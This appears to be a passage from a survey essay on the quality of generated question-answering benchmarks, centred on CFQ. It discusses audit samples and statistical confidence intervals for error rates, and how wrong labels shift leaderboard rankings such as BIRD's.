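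In *CombEval*, Zhou, Kuželka and colleagues (2026) studied how wording affects models' accuracy on mathematics problems. Their program generates counting problems, such as finding the number of ways to choose and arrange five of seven books under certain conditions, and a solver computes the exact answers. Changing the wording of the templates while keeping the problems' underlying structure the same affected accuracy to some extent, especially in less capable models. GPT-5.5, one of the strongest models in the study, was less affected.

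Training on template questions probably makes a model more sensitive to wording. Diallo and Zouaq trained their models on tens of thousands of template questions, so the models could rely on the templates' fixed phrases, whereas Zhou and colleagues gave models only the problem and the answer format. If training has this effect, the performance gap between generated and human-worded questions depends partly on whether a model was trained on generated ones, as the models in most CFQ experiments were.

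### When a language model writes the questions

A language model can now write test questions directly. Unlike the method behind CFQ, this uses no generation rules, leaves no record of how the parts fit together and does not guarantee that the answer is right. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two human-written reading tests, CondaQA for negation and DROP for reasoning about quantities. They also had the model edit passages and questions to test whether small changes in the text led to the right changes in the answers.

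One of the researchers judged 72.8% of the generated CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the generated DROP questions valid, meaning that they followed the original instructions to the human writers. Sixteen language-technology researchers then compared human-written and generated questions without knowing which was which. They accepted 64.5% of the generated CondaQA questions and 58.1% of the human-written ones. For DROP, they accepted 81.2% of the generated questions and 78.1% of the human-written ones.

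The generated questions looked at least as good, but they were easier. After removing invalid and ambiguous items, the researchers tested seven models, and all seven scored higher on the generated version of DROP than on the original. On a scale of 0 to 100, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 75.2 on the original and 92.7 on the generated version, and GPT-4o scored 62.8 and 83.9. On CondaQA, six models scored higher on the generated version, and Llama 3.3 scored the same on both.

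Model rankings on the human-written and generated sets differed sharply on CondaQA's strictest score but little on DROP. The CondaQA score counts a question only if a model answers it correctly for all four versions of a passage. GPT-4o came last on the human-written set and first on the generated one, while Gemini 2.5 Flash went from first to last. GPT-4o may have benefited because a model from the same family wrote the generated questions, and some of these scores varied by several points between runs. On DROP, only Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash traded places.

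The loss of difficulty doesn't automatically apply to CFQ, because its designers set the complexity of its questions directly and its MCD splits were very hard for the models of their time. The result about inspection does apply. Experts who read the items one by one did not notice that the generated test was easier, so a manual audit can find that questions are natural and correctly labelled without showing that scores on them mean the same as scores on human-written questions.

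### The debate over artificial language

Much of the argument is about accidental cues, which let a model answer correctly for the wrong reason. Kuhnle and Copestake (2017), in *Deep learning evaluation using deep linguistic processing*, argue for artificial data by pointing to such cues in questions about photographs. People rarely ask about things that are not in the picture, so "yes" is usually the right answer to "Do you see a…?" Similarly, "snow" is often the right answer to "What covers the ground?", so a model can give it without using the image. They compare such models to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unconscious signals from its owner. A program that places shapes and colours at random removes most of these cues.

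Generated data can have its own cues, however. SCAN's commands translate so regularly that a model can succeed by moving a pointer along the input and translating one word at a time. *Jump to better conclusions* shows this with NACS, which swaps SCAN's inputs and outputs so that this strategy no longer works. Models that did well on SCAN did much worse on NACS. A designer can find such a regularity and remove it by changing the program that generates the data, whereas removing one from human-written data usually means collecting new questions.

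Generated data has a clearer advantage in that its structure is known. Schmidt and colleagues built their own data because existing question sets consist mostly of unrelated questions. Such sets rarely recombine the same parts, so when a model fails on a complex question, researchers cannot check whether it could handle the parts separately.

A program can also write sentences that people seldom produce. Crowd workers earn more by working quickly, which encourages short, simple descriptions. Kuhnle and Copestake's program writes captions such as "Twice as many red shapes as yellow shapes are circles." CFQ's long chains of possessives go well beyond this and arguably test a skill that few users need. That is acceptable for diagnosis, because a failure still shows which construction a model cannot handle, but it does not show how often the model would fail in use.

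*The Paradox of the Compositionality of Natural Language* (Dankers, Bruni and Hupkes, 2021) raises a more basic objection, about what it means to combine parts. In artificial tests, a phrase means the same thing in every context, just as 3 + 5 is 8 wherever it appears. "Walk twice after jump thrice" works like this, but ordinary sentences often don't. In "She hated bananas and she liked dates", the first half helps to settle what "dates" means. "Kicked the bucket" is usually an idiom, but not in "the child kicked the bucket off the pavement". A model that always built meaning from the parts alone would fail on such sentences. CFQ makes slight use of context, as with "editor", but it has no idioms.

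Dankers and colleagues tested English-to-Dutch translation models by joining two sentences with "and", changing the first and checking whether the translation of the second stayed the same. It often changed, sometimes to a mistake and sometimes to an acceptable alternative, so the right answer is less clear than in SCAN. Models trained on more data, up to 69 million sentence pairs, were more consistent. When the researchers swapped synonyms such as "aubergine" and "eggplant", translations were more consistent in template sentences than in natural ones. A test made only of templates would have overstated how reliably the models treat synonyms alike.

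Kuhnle and Copestake accept that artificial data is no substitute for real data, but call it a necessary test of language understanding. The word "necessary" is hard to defend because, as Chaabouni and colleagues point out, networks that fail on SCAN have been very successful in practice. They may succeed because natural data contains more evidence about how words combine. In the NACS paper, a recurrent network trained on English–French data with the single added sentence "I am daxy" correctly translated 70.8% of new sentences containing "daxy", far more than Lake and Baroni's networks managed with "jump".

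Test designers can keep some control while using human text by selecting existing sentences, as in the French adjective test. However, that test's source collection of more than 1.6 million sentence pairs yielded only 659 test sentences.

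## The CFQ authors' check of 50 questions

Every exact-match score on CFQ assumes that the stored queries are correct. Keysers and colleagues checked this by hand on 50 questions drawn at random from the finished data set. They describe the check in an appendix to their paper and print all 50 questions. They judged every query correct, but called three of the questions debatable because they sound somewhat unnatural.

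The printed list lets readers judge the English but omits the queries and answers, so anyone who wants to repeat the check has to look them up in the released data. Keysers and colleagues do not report how many people checked the queries, what written criteria they used, or how often two checkers agreed. The checkers were apparently members of the team that built the generator. Someone who misunderstands a Freebase relation may write a wrong rule and then, for the same reason, approve the queries it produces. A later outside audit by Zhang and colleagues reached a very different result.

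Even so, the CFQ team did more than most dataset creators. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets. Of the papers that used human annotators, only 18% reported an error rate. They recommend inspecting a sample of every finished dataset and ideally having at least two people label each item, so that agreement is meaningful. For their own survey, one person read the papers several times.

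### Three debatable questions

The question about Levi Seeley's "spouse and parent" is odd because Freebase contains false family records. It lists 502 entries as both the spouse and the parent of the same person. For example, it lists Anne Dacre as both the spouse and the parent of Christopher Conyers. Similar errors occasionally produce questions about a "parent and child" or "spouse and sibling".

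The question about Kumudu Munasinghe and a country's employee needs no false record, only Freebase's shared entry for a country and its government.

The last of the three begins "What character was influenced by a costume designer" and lists Calderón de la Barca, Shakespeare, Buñuel and Unamuno as further influences. Freebase commonly uses the same entry for a real person and a film character who represents them. A real person portrayed in a film can therefore be the answer to a question about characters, including one about who influenced them.

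Correcting the 502 records would remove the impossible spouses. The other two oddities would remain because they come from how Freebase categorizes things. The filter for odd questions did not catch them either.

### Natural by which standard?

Keysers and colleagues marked questions that sound odd because of something in Freebase. They did not mark these three, which come from the same list:

- "What Italian film director directed Children of Hannibal?"
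- "Which male person was a sibling of Andrew Klavan?"
- "Was Eric Massa a cinematographer's parent's sibling's American sibling?"

All three questions are grammatical, but only the one about *Children of Hannibal* is clearly something a person would ask. Someone might want to know about Andrew Klavan's family, but would ask "Who is Andrew Klavan's brother?" The question about Eric Massa has no obvious purpose. A parent's sibling's sibling is an aunt, an uncle or the parent, any of which would be shorter to say, and the question doesn't specify a particular cinematographer.

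Before their crowdsourcing study, Linjordet and Balog had three researchers comment on 75 questions from other generated sets. They sorted the comments into five dimensions, which can also separate these complaints: grammar, form, meaning, answerability and factuality. Form covers questions that sound like a quiz, and meaning covers questions that are overly specific or contain a redundant condition. A grammatical question can therefore still be unnatural in several ways.

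By this broader standard, far more than three of the 50 CFQ questions are unnatural. Fourteen of the 50 list three or more film jobs in a row, such as "director, cinematographer, and star". A 6% rate of unnatural questions is reasonable only if "unnatural" means describing an odd or impossible situation.

When Linjordet and Balog tested existing question-answering systems on questions that people had reworded to sound more natural, performance fell by up to 78%.

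### What a clean sample of 50 can rule out

If a share p of CFQ's queries is wrong, a random question has a correct query with probability 1 − p, and 50 random questions all have correct queries with probability (1 − p)^50.

| Share of wrong queries | Wrong queries in CFQ | Chance that a sample of 50 contains none |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 2,400 | 61% |
| 2% | about 4,800 | 36% |
| 5% | about 12,000 | 8% |
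| 5.8% | about 13,900 | 5% |
| 10% | about 23,900 | 0.5% |

Finding no errors in 50 questions rules out error rates above about 5.8% at 95% confidence. Thousands of queries in the data set could still be faulty, since a sample of 50 could easily miss them all. The team would have needed 299 questions without an error to lower that limit to 1%, and about 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%.

These figures hold only if the readers noticed every wrong query in the sample. If they overlooked half of them, the limit would double to about 11.6%, or 27,800 queries. A larger sample would not fix this, because the same readers would keep overlooking the same kinds of error.

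The three debatable questions are 6% of the sample, but the true rate could be higher or lower. The textbook method, which adds and subtracts a margin based on the observed rate, gives a range from −0.6% to 12.6%, and a negative rate is impossible. When a sample contains no errors, the margin shrinks to zero, as *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) points out, so the method would imply with certainty that CFQ has no wrong queries.

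The Wilson interval avoids both problems. It looks for the true rates that could plausibly have produced the sample, and bases the margin on the true rate instead of the observed one. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) derives it by solving a quadratic equation, which can be written as:

```
(p − θ)² = z² × θ(1 − θ) / n
```

Here p is the observed rate, θ is the true rate, n is the sample size, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For p = 0.06 and n = 50, the two solutions are 2.1% and 16.2%, so between about 4,900 and 38,800 CFQ questions would count as debatable by the team's standard. For p = 0, the solutions are 0% and 7.1%. The 7.1% limit is higher than 5.8% because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

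Larger samples narrow the range slowly. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) calculates that if 5% of the items in a set are wrong, a sample of 100 gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way, and a sample of 200 gives 2.75. *ListQA* (2026), a human-written set of questions whose answers are lists, reports its check more fully. Its makers compared 481 reference answers with the source tables and found 8 errors, a rate of 1.7% with a Wilson interval from 0.8% to 3.2%.

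If the aim is only to decide whether a set is good enough, the 2024 study suggests acceptance sampling. Inspectors fix in advance how many items to read and how many errors to tolerate, then accept or reject the whole set. For a set of about 25,000 sentences, a plan that treated a 2% error rate as acceptable and 5% as unacceptable required reading 305 sentences, about six times as many items as the CFQ team printed.

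### The same check on two related sets

Tsarkov and colleagues, all six of whom had worked on CFQ, repeated the check on two of their larger sets, U-CFQ and X-CFQ. U-CFQ uses nearly the same rules as CFQ, while X-CFQ adds vocabulary and sentence structures. Neither set went through grounding.

| Set | Rules | Wrong queries in 50 | Unnatural questions in 50 | 95% interval for unnatural questions |
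|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFQ | 443 | 0 | 3 | 2% to 16% |
| U-CFQ | 444 | 0 | 6 | 6% to 24% |
| X-CFQ | 799 | 0 | 24 | 35% to 61% |

Tsarkov and colleagues conclude that unnatural questions are about twice as common in U-CFQ as in CFQ because grounding removed some of them from CFQ. This is plausible, but the intervals overlap so much that the difference between three unnatural questions in CFQ and six in U-CFQ could easily be chance. The difference between CFQ and X-CFQ is too large to attribute to chance. The words for family and religion added in X-CFQ produce questions about a "religion's costume designer" or someone's "child, spouse, father, and sibling".

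Tsarkov and colleagues also marked questions inconsistently. In U-CFQ, they marked a question about an art director's "parent and child" because nobody can be both. They did not mark "Did M1 marry and influence a art director's sibling, child, and spouse?", although it has the same form as the question about Levi Seeley's spouse and parent. In X-CFQ, they did not mark a question about an art director's "spouse, father, husband, and wife". By their own standard, the true counts are therefore probably higher than 6 and 24. A second reader with written criteria would probably have caught these omissions.

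### One faulty rule, many faulty questions

Each faulty rule in a data generator produces a group of errors. Li, Hogg and Cohn (2024), in *Advancing Spatial Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measured how widespread such errors are in StepGame, a generated test in which a model reads several sentences about where objects are and works out the position of one relative to another. They read all 214 of the crowd-written sentence templates and found 14 that contradicted the stored relation. For example, a template meant to put A to the right of B put B to the right of A.

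| Sentences needed for the answer | Test items with a faulty sentence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.6% |
| 2 | 15.0% |
| 5 | 32.5% |
| 10 | 54.3% |

These figures are for items with no irrelevant sentences. They are almost what a 7.6% chance of a fault in each sentence would produce, which is 54.8% for ten sentences. The hardest items, meant to test reasoning over many steps, were the least reliable. Four of the faulty templates could not be repaired in the existing data, so Li and colleagues removed the sentences that used them. In two of these cases, the same sentence stood for several relations, and nobody could tell which one was meant.

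CFQ's longer questions are more exposed for the same reason, since they use more rules. There is direct evidence of faults that follow rules, because Tsarkov and colleagues list the kinds of CFQ question that their revised grammar excludes. The last two columns of the table below compare these groups with the sample of 50:

| Excluded questions | Number in CFQ | Chance that a sample of 50 contains none | In the printed sample |
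|---|---|---|---|
| Use "actor" as a role, as in "M0's actor" | 9,037 | 15% | One, not marked |
| Treat a country as an organisation | 1,306 | 76% | One, marked debatable |
| Require a writer who is not a person | 930 | 82% | None apparent |
| Speak of "playing a film" | 34 | 99% | None |

Some questions belong to more than one group. Altogether, the revised grammar excludes 10,456 questions, or 4.4% of CFQ.

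Under CFQ's rules, "M0's actor" always means the actor who played a character called M0, although most readers would first think of an actor in a film called M0. Tsarkov and colleagues write that this sometimes led to "non-obvious SPARQL queries", and they removed every such question for lack of a better solution. One of the 50 printed questions mentions "Théo Van Horn's actor". The original check passed it without comment, so the people who checked it evidently shared the assumption behind the rule.

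Seven of the 50 questions contain the word "male" or "female" and use another rule that the team later revised. CFQ looks up gender only in the Freebase relation for real people, even though it includes fictional characters elsewhere. Tsarkov and colleagues call this an apparent oversight. It probably doesn't affect those seven questions, which seem to concern real people, but a query about a male character could miss someone who exists only in fiction.

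The 5.8% limit holds whether the errors are scattered or grouped, because every question had the same chance of being drawn. But grouping changes what the rate means. If 1% of the queries are wrong and one rule causes all the errors, they all affect a single construction.

Grouping also makes it more useful to find a single flawed question. One question about a country's employee in a sample of 50 suggests that the dataset contains about 4,800 of them, with a very wide margin of error. Searching for the construction gives the actual number, 1,306, and makes it possible to remove them all.

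### Sampling by rule

A random sample of questions covers common rules more often than rare ones. A sample of 50 has about a 60% chance of missing a rule that appears in 1% of CFQ's questions. If CFQ had 100 such rules, the sample would miss about 60 of them. The selection step favoured rare rules, which helps a little.

An auditor can instead sample by rule, picking a few questions that use each rule and reading them next to their queries. CFQ's records make this possible even for outsiders who have never seen the full grammar. For example, the record for the question about Agustín Almodóvar and *Deadfall* includes the rule that links the role of executive producer to Freebase's `film.producer.films_executive_produced`. A short search would find every other question that uses that rule.

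Reading five questions for each of the 443 rules would mean reading at most 2,215 questions, and far fewer in practice because each question uses many rules. The 194 knowledge rules deserve particular attention because a wrong link to Freebase leaves the English looking normal, whereas an error in a grammar rule often shows in the wording.

The example questions for each rule should differ in length and in the kinds of entity they mention. The same rule can produce a phrase that makes sense in one question but not in another. For example, a film character can have an actor, but "Was M1 a company's actor?" makes no sense. An auditor who reads five similar questions could miss this.

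Sampling by rule covers rare rules as heavily as common ones, so the share of faulty items it finds is not the error rate of the data set. To estimate that rate, an auditor has to count how many questions each fault affects or draw a separate random sample. Sampling by rule also leaves some combinations of rules unchecked. There are 97,903 possible pairs of CFQ rules, and although many never occur together, no team could read examples of all the larger combinations. The MCD test sets consist largely of combinations that are rare or absent in training, so a fault that appears only when certain rules are combined could be much more common there than in CFQ as a whole.

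## An outside audit of CFQ that disagreed with its authors

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues, who had no part in building CFQ, read 60 of its items and judged 43 correct (71.67%). The CFQ authors at Google had found no wrong query in their own sample of 50. Zhang and colleagues checked CFQ as part of an audit of 16 question sets, presented at NeurIPS that year, to find out how far to trust the sets that researchers use to test language models connected to a knowledge graph.

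Zhang and colleagues read 300 items from ComplexWebQuestions and 100 from WebQSP, because about 30 recent papers had tested systems on one or both. They drew 60 items at random from most of the other sets. Two annotators who knew the field independently judged each item's question, answer and, if it had one, query, then settled their disagreements by discussion.

The table compares CFQ with four other sets. MetaQA is also about films, but it builds all its questions from only 511 patterns.

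| Set | Items read | Judged correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFQ | 60 | 71.67% | 59.2% to 81.5% |
| WebQSP | 100 | 52.00% | 42.3% to 61.5% |
| ComplexWebQuestions | 300 | 49.33% | 43.7% to 55.0% |
| GrailQA | 60 | 30.00% | 19.9% to 42.5% |
| MetaQA | 60 | 20.00% | 11.8% to 31.8% |

Only FreebaseQA, a collection of trivia questions, scored higher than CFQ, at 98.67%. CFQ's result is still poor. If the true error rate is 17 in 60, about 68,000 of its 239,357 items are faulty, and the interval runs from about 44,000 to 98,000.

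### Chance cannot explain the gap

Luck is very unlikely to explain a difference this large between two samples from the same data set. If both teams applied the same standard and 17 of the 110 items they read between them were faulty, the chance that all 17 would fall into the outside team's 60 is about 1 in 100,000. If the three questions that Keysers and colleagues called debatable also count as faulty, the chance of a split at least as uneven as 3 against 17 is about 1 in 500.

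The teams therefore measured different things, or at least one of them judged badly. The results for GrailQA suggest the first explanation. Its makers estimated an error rate of 5.6% after checking whether each wording matched its query, while Zhang and colleagues rejected 70% of the items they read. That gap is more than twice as wide as the one for CFQ, and here too one team checked the queries while the other started with the answers.

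Audits of BIRD, a set of human-written questions with SQL queries, disagree just as widely. Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026), in *SALUS*, list one audit that found errors in 6.9% of BIRD's development set and another that found them in 50.1%. They read 200 random items themselves and found errors in 34%. They attribute the spread to differences in method and in what counts as an error. For a second set, Spider 2.0-Snow, *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* gives an error rate of 62.8%, while *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken*, by the same team, gives 66.1%.

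### What the 17 faulty items could be

The appendix by Zhang and colleagues lists more than 30 faulty items from other sets and none from CFQ. Their conference slides give no breakdown for CFQ either. Any account of the 17 items therefore has to be inferred from how CFQ works and how the annotators treated other sets.

Every answer in CFQ came from running a query on Freebase, so an answer can be wrong only if the query does not fit the question or if Freebase's data is false, incomplete or out of date. If the annotators flagged an item whose answer is correct, they must have objected to its wording or made a mistake.

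Wrong queries can probably account for only a few of the 17. When Tsarkov and colleagues later revised the grammar, they excluded 4.4% of CFQ's questions, which would be two or three items in a sample of 60. Scattered errors can affect at most about 1.5% of the queries, because a Transformer reproduced 98.5% of the stored queries on a random split, and no model can predict mistakes that follow no pattern. A faulty rule could affect more, because models learn it along with the rest. But if faulty rules had made 28% of the queries wrong, Keysers and colleagues would have had to miss about 14 errors in the 50 questions they checked.

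False "No" answers cannot explain most of the 17 either. About 27% of CFQ's items have the answer "No", so a sample of 60 would contain about 16. More than half of those would have to be false to explain most of the 17, but a question with swapped names seldom happens to describe a real connection. A few may be false and others impossible to confirm, and Zhang and colleagues do not describe what their annotators did when they could not confirm an answer.

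Outdated answers are probably less of a problem for CFQ than for WebQSP, which asks about the president of Peru "now". CFQ mostly asks who directed, married or influenced whom, and a "Yes" about a past event stays true. Lists can still go out of date. One MetaQA question asks for the release dates of films by the director of *Rosemary's Baby*, and the annotators faulted its answer of 18 dates partly because it lacked a film from 2023. CFQ has similar questions, such as "What did an editor and cinematographer of Tongue Twister Variations direct?", and its answers come from Freebase, which is no longer updated.

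Answer lists that were never complete are a larger problem. Zhang and colleagues count an answer as inaccurate if it omits other valid answers, as with the GrailQA answer that gave only one Eocene fossil. About 45% of CFQ's questions are open, so a sample of 60 would contain about 27 open questions. Many of these ask about matters that no database records in full. Ten of the 50 questions that Keysers and colleagues print concern who influenced whom, including "Who influenced and was influenced by Black Dynamite's star?" An annotator looking for a complete and verifiable answer to that question would have trouble accepting any list.

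The wording of CFQ's questions may also have lowered its score. The annotators marked a ComplexWebQuestions item as ambiguous because it asks who inspired "the famous person who went to Willem II College" without naming that person. The stored answers, which include Delacroix and Millet, point to Vincent van Gogh, who attended the school. Compositional questions are meant to identify people by description, and CFQ's do so constantly. "What did a sibling of Louise Rohr executive produce, produce, and edit?" would fail if the annotators required a name.

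It is uncertain how much unclear wording lowered the percentages. Zhang and colleagues call the figure a rate of factual correctness and mention MetaQA's poor clarity separately from its low correctness, but they attribute WebQSP's 52% to poor questions as well as inaccurate answers. Questions were evidently not marked down for being too easy, since FreebaseQA scored 98.67% even though Zhang and colleagues consider many of its questions overly simple.

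Most of the 17 faults most likely come from incomplete lists and disputed wording. Neither would contradict Keysers and colleagues, who claimed only that the queries express the questions correctly. Both audits can be right about what they measured, so CFQ users have to decide which measurement matters for their experiment.

### Errors in the audit itself

Some of the audit's numbers are inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues give MetaQA's rate as 20% in their table and 25% in their text. FreebaseQA's rate of 98.67% is impossible with the stated sample of 60, where one error would give 98.33%. Two errors in 150 items would give 98.67%, and the appendix does print two FreebaseQA items with faults other than simplicity, so the sample may have been larger than the table states.

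Zhang and colleagues' average also doesn't match their table. They report 57% correctness across all 16 sets, but the table's 15 rows average 55.9%. (The two versions of LC-QuAD share a row.) Weighting each row by the number of items read lowers the average to about 54%. They also write that more than half of the sets fall below 60%, but only seven of the 15 rows do, or eight of the 16 sets if both versions of LC-QuAD count.

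At least one of the printed judgements contains a factual mistake. The annotators rejected a GrailQA question about the time zone 12.75 hours ahead of UTC partly because they believed that no such standard offset exists, but New Zealand's Chatham Islands use it. The rejection is still justified because the question is close to unintelligible ("has been offset what number of times?"), but the example shows that annotators can make factual errors even when two people read each item.

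These slips don't affect the figure for CFQ, since 43 out of 60 is 71.67%. But they make the audit look hastily assembled, which is a reason to treat its rates as rough. Another reason is that the audit includes no figure for how often the two annotators agreed before they talked. In Zhou and colleagues' audit of BIRD, two doctoral students agreed on 86% of 298 items. If the CFQ annotators agreed equally often, discussion decided about eight of the 60 verdicts, enough to move the rate by several points in either direction.

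A literature search in December 2026 found no reply to the CFQ figure from CFQ's authors or anyone else. The closest thing to a reply concerns KGQAGen-10k, which Zhang and colleagues built as a better alternative. *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* (2025) cites a 10.38% failure rate on that set and notes that the causes remain unclear. That rate matches the share of questions on which GPT-4o's first answer was wrong even with the supporting facts in its prompt.

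### What the finding means for CFQ scores

The faults that Zhang and colleagues found probably have little effect on scores on CFQ's standard test. The test compares queries, with placeholders for the names, and a false fact in Freebase does not make the target query wrong. A correct model loses points only when the target query is wrong, and the evidence suggests that this is true of far fewer than 28% of them.

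Keysers and colleagues wrote that they would also like to see how models perform on CFQ as an ordinary question-answering test. Such a test scores answers, so the result depends on where the model finds its facts. A system that writes the correct query and runs it on the same copy of Freebase will match every stored answer that came from a correct query, including the false ones. A model that answers from its own, more accurate knowledge will lose points where the stored answer is false.

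Wrong answer labels also hide differences between models. Suppose, as a worst case, that 28.3% of the stored answers in a set of yes/no questions are wrong, and that the errors are unrelated to what the models find difficult. A model then gains a point when it is right and the label is right, or when both are wrong:

```
measured score = a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e

a = share of questions the model really gets right
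e = share of wrong labels (0.283)

a = 1.00  →  71.7%
a = 0.90  →  67.3%
a = 0.80  →  63.0%
```

A perfect model would score 71.7%, and a real lead of ten points would shrink to 4.3. On open questions, a wrong answer seldom matches a wrong label, so the lead would shrink only to about 7.2 points. Errors like these make a test less sensitive but leave the better model ahead on average. The order can change when the errors favour one model.

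### How corrected labels change rankings

Nobody seems to have rescored models on a corrected CFQ, but there is direct evidence from BIRD. Its leaderboard measures execution accuracy by running the model's query and the stored query and comparing the results. A wrong stored query therefore affects the score if it returns a different result from a correct one.

For *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Choi and two colleagues drew 100 random questions from BIRD's development set and corrected the 48 that they found faulty. They then ran 16 publicly available systems on both versions. Twelve systems scored higher after the corrections and four scored lower, with relative changes from −7% to +31%. These are some of the largest movements:

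| System | Change in score | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHESS | +31% | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| GenaSQL | +27% | 6 | 1 (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | +29% | 14 | 5 |
| Contextual-SQL | fell | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | fell | 2 | 11 |
| GSR | +3% | 4 | 13 |

CHESS rose from 62% to 81% largely because its correct queries had been scored as wrong against the old labels. Jin and colleagues had changed only the stored query in 12 of the questions it gained, and in 11 of those the query CHESS had written for the original version already matched the correction. Five of the 12 stored queries had left out DISTINCT, the SQL keyword that makes a count ignore duplicates. Another system, SFT CodeS-15B, lost two questions that had been scored as correct only because it made the same omission as the human annotators.

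The 16 systems ranked in a similar order on the uncorrected sample and on the whole development set, with a rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 means the same order. After the corrections, the correlation with the original order on the sample was only 0.32. With 16 systems, that figure is uncertain (a rough 95% interval is about −0.2 to 0.7), so the ranking may have changed moderately or almost completely. Some of the change may also come from running the systems again on reworded questions, since Jin and colleagues changed the question text in 19 cases and the background information in 17.

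The ranking also depended on what people corrected. When they repaired only the SQL queries and left unclear questions as they were, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.59 with the ranking on the fully corrected sample. Two careful teams could thus produce different rankings from the same data if one looked mainly at the queries, as Keysers and colleagues did, and the other also judged the questions.

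A statistical argument leads to similar caution about small leads. Zhou and colleagues estimate that about 37% of BIRD's development set is faulty even after its makers' review in November 2025, which left 47 of the 68 errors in their sample unchanged. Correcting one item can change the gap between two systems by at most two questions, if one system gains it and the other loses it. For 564 faulty items out of 1,534, they calculate how far such changes could move the gap by chance:

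```
standard deviation of the gap ≤ 2 × √564 / 1,534 = 3.10 points
smallest reliable lead         = 1.645 × 3.10    = 5.09 points
```

By this measure, the top system on the development set cannot be distinguished from the next 20. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation overstates the uncertainty because it assumes that every correction changes the gap by the maximum amount. It also assumes that each correction is equally likely to help either system. The results for CHESS and SFT CodeS-15B suggest that corrections tend to help some systems repeatedly, in which case they could erase even a lead of more than five points.

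Published leads are often much smaller than that. *MCI-SQL* (2026) reports 76.41% on BIRD's hidden test set for its own system, against 76.02% for Chase-SQL, and calls this the state of the art among published methods. The lead is about seven questions out of 1,789. On the development set, Chase-SQL leads by about the same number of questions.

A hidden test set may not help, because it can share the faults of the public one. Zhou and colleagues compared the rankings of 30 leading systems on the two sets and found a correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.66. They would have expected only about 0.41 if the hidden labels were clean and the public ones were as noisy as they estimate. The higher correlation could mean that the two sets share errors or that the noise estimate is too high. In CFQ, the training and test sets certainly share errors, because the same rules generated the questions in both.

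That difference makes it risky to apply BIRD's result to CFQ. People wrote BIRD's queries one at a time, so a system can be marked wrong for not repeating a mistake it could not have predicted. A model trained on 96,000 CFQ questions learns the rules along with their faults, and correcting the rules would probably change the scores of all such models similarly.

Models that learn CFQ from a few examples in a prompt are more exposed to its unusual rules, because they interpret whatever the examples don't cover as ordinary English. For example, CFQ treats M0 in "M0's actor" as a character rather than a film, and 3.8% of its questions use "actor" this way. Misreading those questions could lower a model's score by nearly as much as Codex's lead over LeAR on the MCD splits, which was about four points.

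## Audits with several annotators and automatic checks

Both audits of CFQ relied on people reading a few dozen items. Makers of newer question sets have added automatic checks, more annotators or both, partly because language models now write many of the questions. Unlike a rule-based program, which repeats its mistakes, a language model can make a different one in every item.

### Running the query

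After auditing 16 older sets, Zhang and colleagues built their own, KGQAGen-10k. To make a question, their program starts from one of 16,000 entities on Wikipedia's list of "vital articles" and collects about 15 neighbouring facts from Wikidata. GPT-4.1 judges whether these facts can support a question that takes at least two steps to answer. If they can't, it names the entities to explore next, and the program adds facts about those. GPT-4.1 then writes the question, the answer and a SPARQL query.

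The program runs the query and keeps the item if the results match the stated answer. If they don't, GPT-4o-mini revises the query up to three times, and the program drops the item if no version returns the stated answer. The program kept 10,787 of 15,451 items (70%).

This procedure removes answers that Wikidata does not support, but its test for keeping an item does not compare the query with the question. The revisions make this weakness worse because they change the query until it returns a predetermined answer.

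Zhang and colleagues read 300 random items from their own benchmark, following the protocol from their audit of the older sets, and judged 289 correct (96.3%, 95% interval 93.5% to 97.9%). Under the same protocol, annotators judged 71.67% of the CFQ items correct, but they were assessing other people's work.

A competing team found a fault that this figure does not reflect. *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* reports that 9.4% of KGQAGen-10k's test questions contain their own answer, word for word. The test set is a random tenth of the data, so a random sample of 300 items should include about 28 such questions. Zhang and colleagues rejected only 11 items for any reason, so they almost certainly passed many questions with this fault. An answer that appears in the question can still be correct, so checking correctness alone would not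 catch the fault. However, the same annotators had listed a question of this kind as faulty in ComplexWebQuestions.

The competing team also found that in 70.8% of the test questions, the entity from which the program had started was one of the answers. Zhang and colleagues had given this entity to systems that search Wikidata as a starting point. Three of those systems scored 59% to 60%, against 54% for GPT-4o without a database, and part of that lead may come from starting at the answer. A program can easily find both faults, one with a text search and the other by comparing two stored fields.

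Other question sets contain queries that run but make poor labels. *Natural Language Knowledge Graph Query Execution* (2026) examined 1,000 reference queries from DBLP-QuAD 2.0, a set about computer science publications. Of these, 122 only return a name or identifier that the question already gives. Almost all of the 1,000 limit the results, usually to ten rows, and 723 do so without specifying an order. A model that writes an equivalent query can therefore get different rows from the reference and lose points.

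A query can also settle an ambiguity without anyone noticing. *Towards Researcher Agents for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026) gives the example "How many unique authors have written science fiction novels?" The stored query returns 2,892 and one by Claude Sonnet 4.6 returns 1,116, because DBpedia has two overlapping relations for a book's genre. The paper calls both queries arguably correct. However, the stored query counts an author once for every book, because its DISTINCT applies to the single row of output.

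*What Does an Ontology Catch?* (2026) describes an automatic check for ambiguous questions. Its program fills seven templates with data from scientific databases and, for each template, also runs queries for plausible alternative readings, such as one that includes narrower categories. If an alternative changes the answer, the question's wording must specify the intended reading, or the program doesn't generate the question. As a second check, a language model wrote its own queries for 30 of the questions without seeing the original queries. All 30 returned the stored answers, which would be unlikely if more than about a tenth of the questions failed to match their queries.

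### Two ratings for each question

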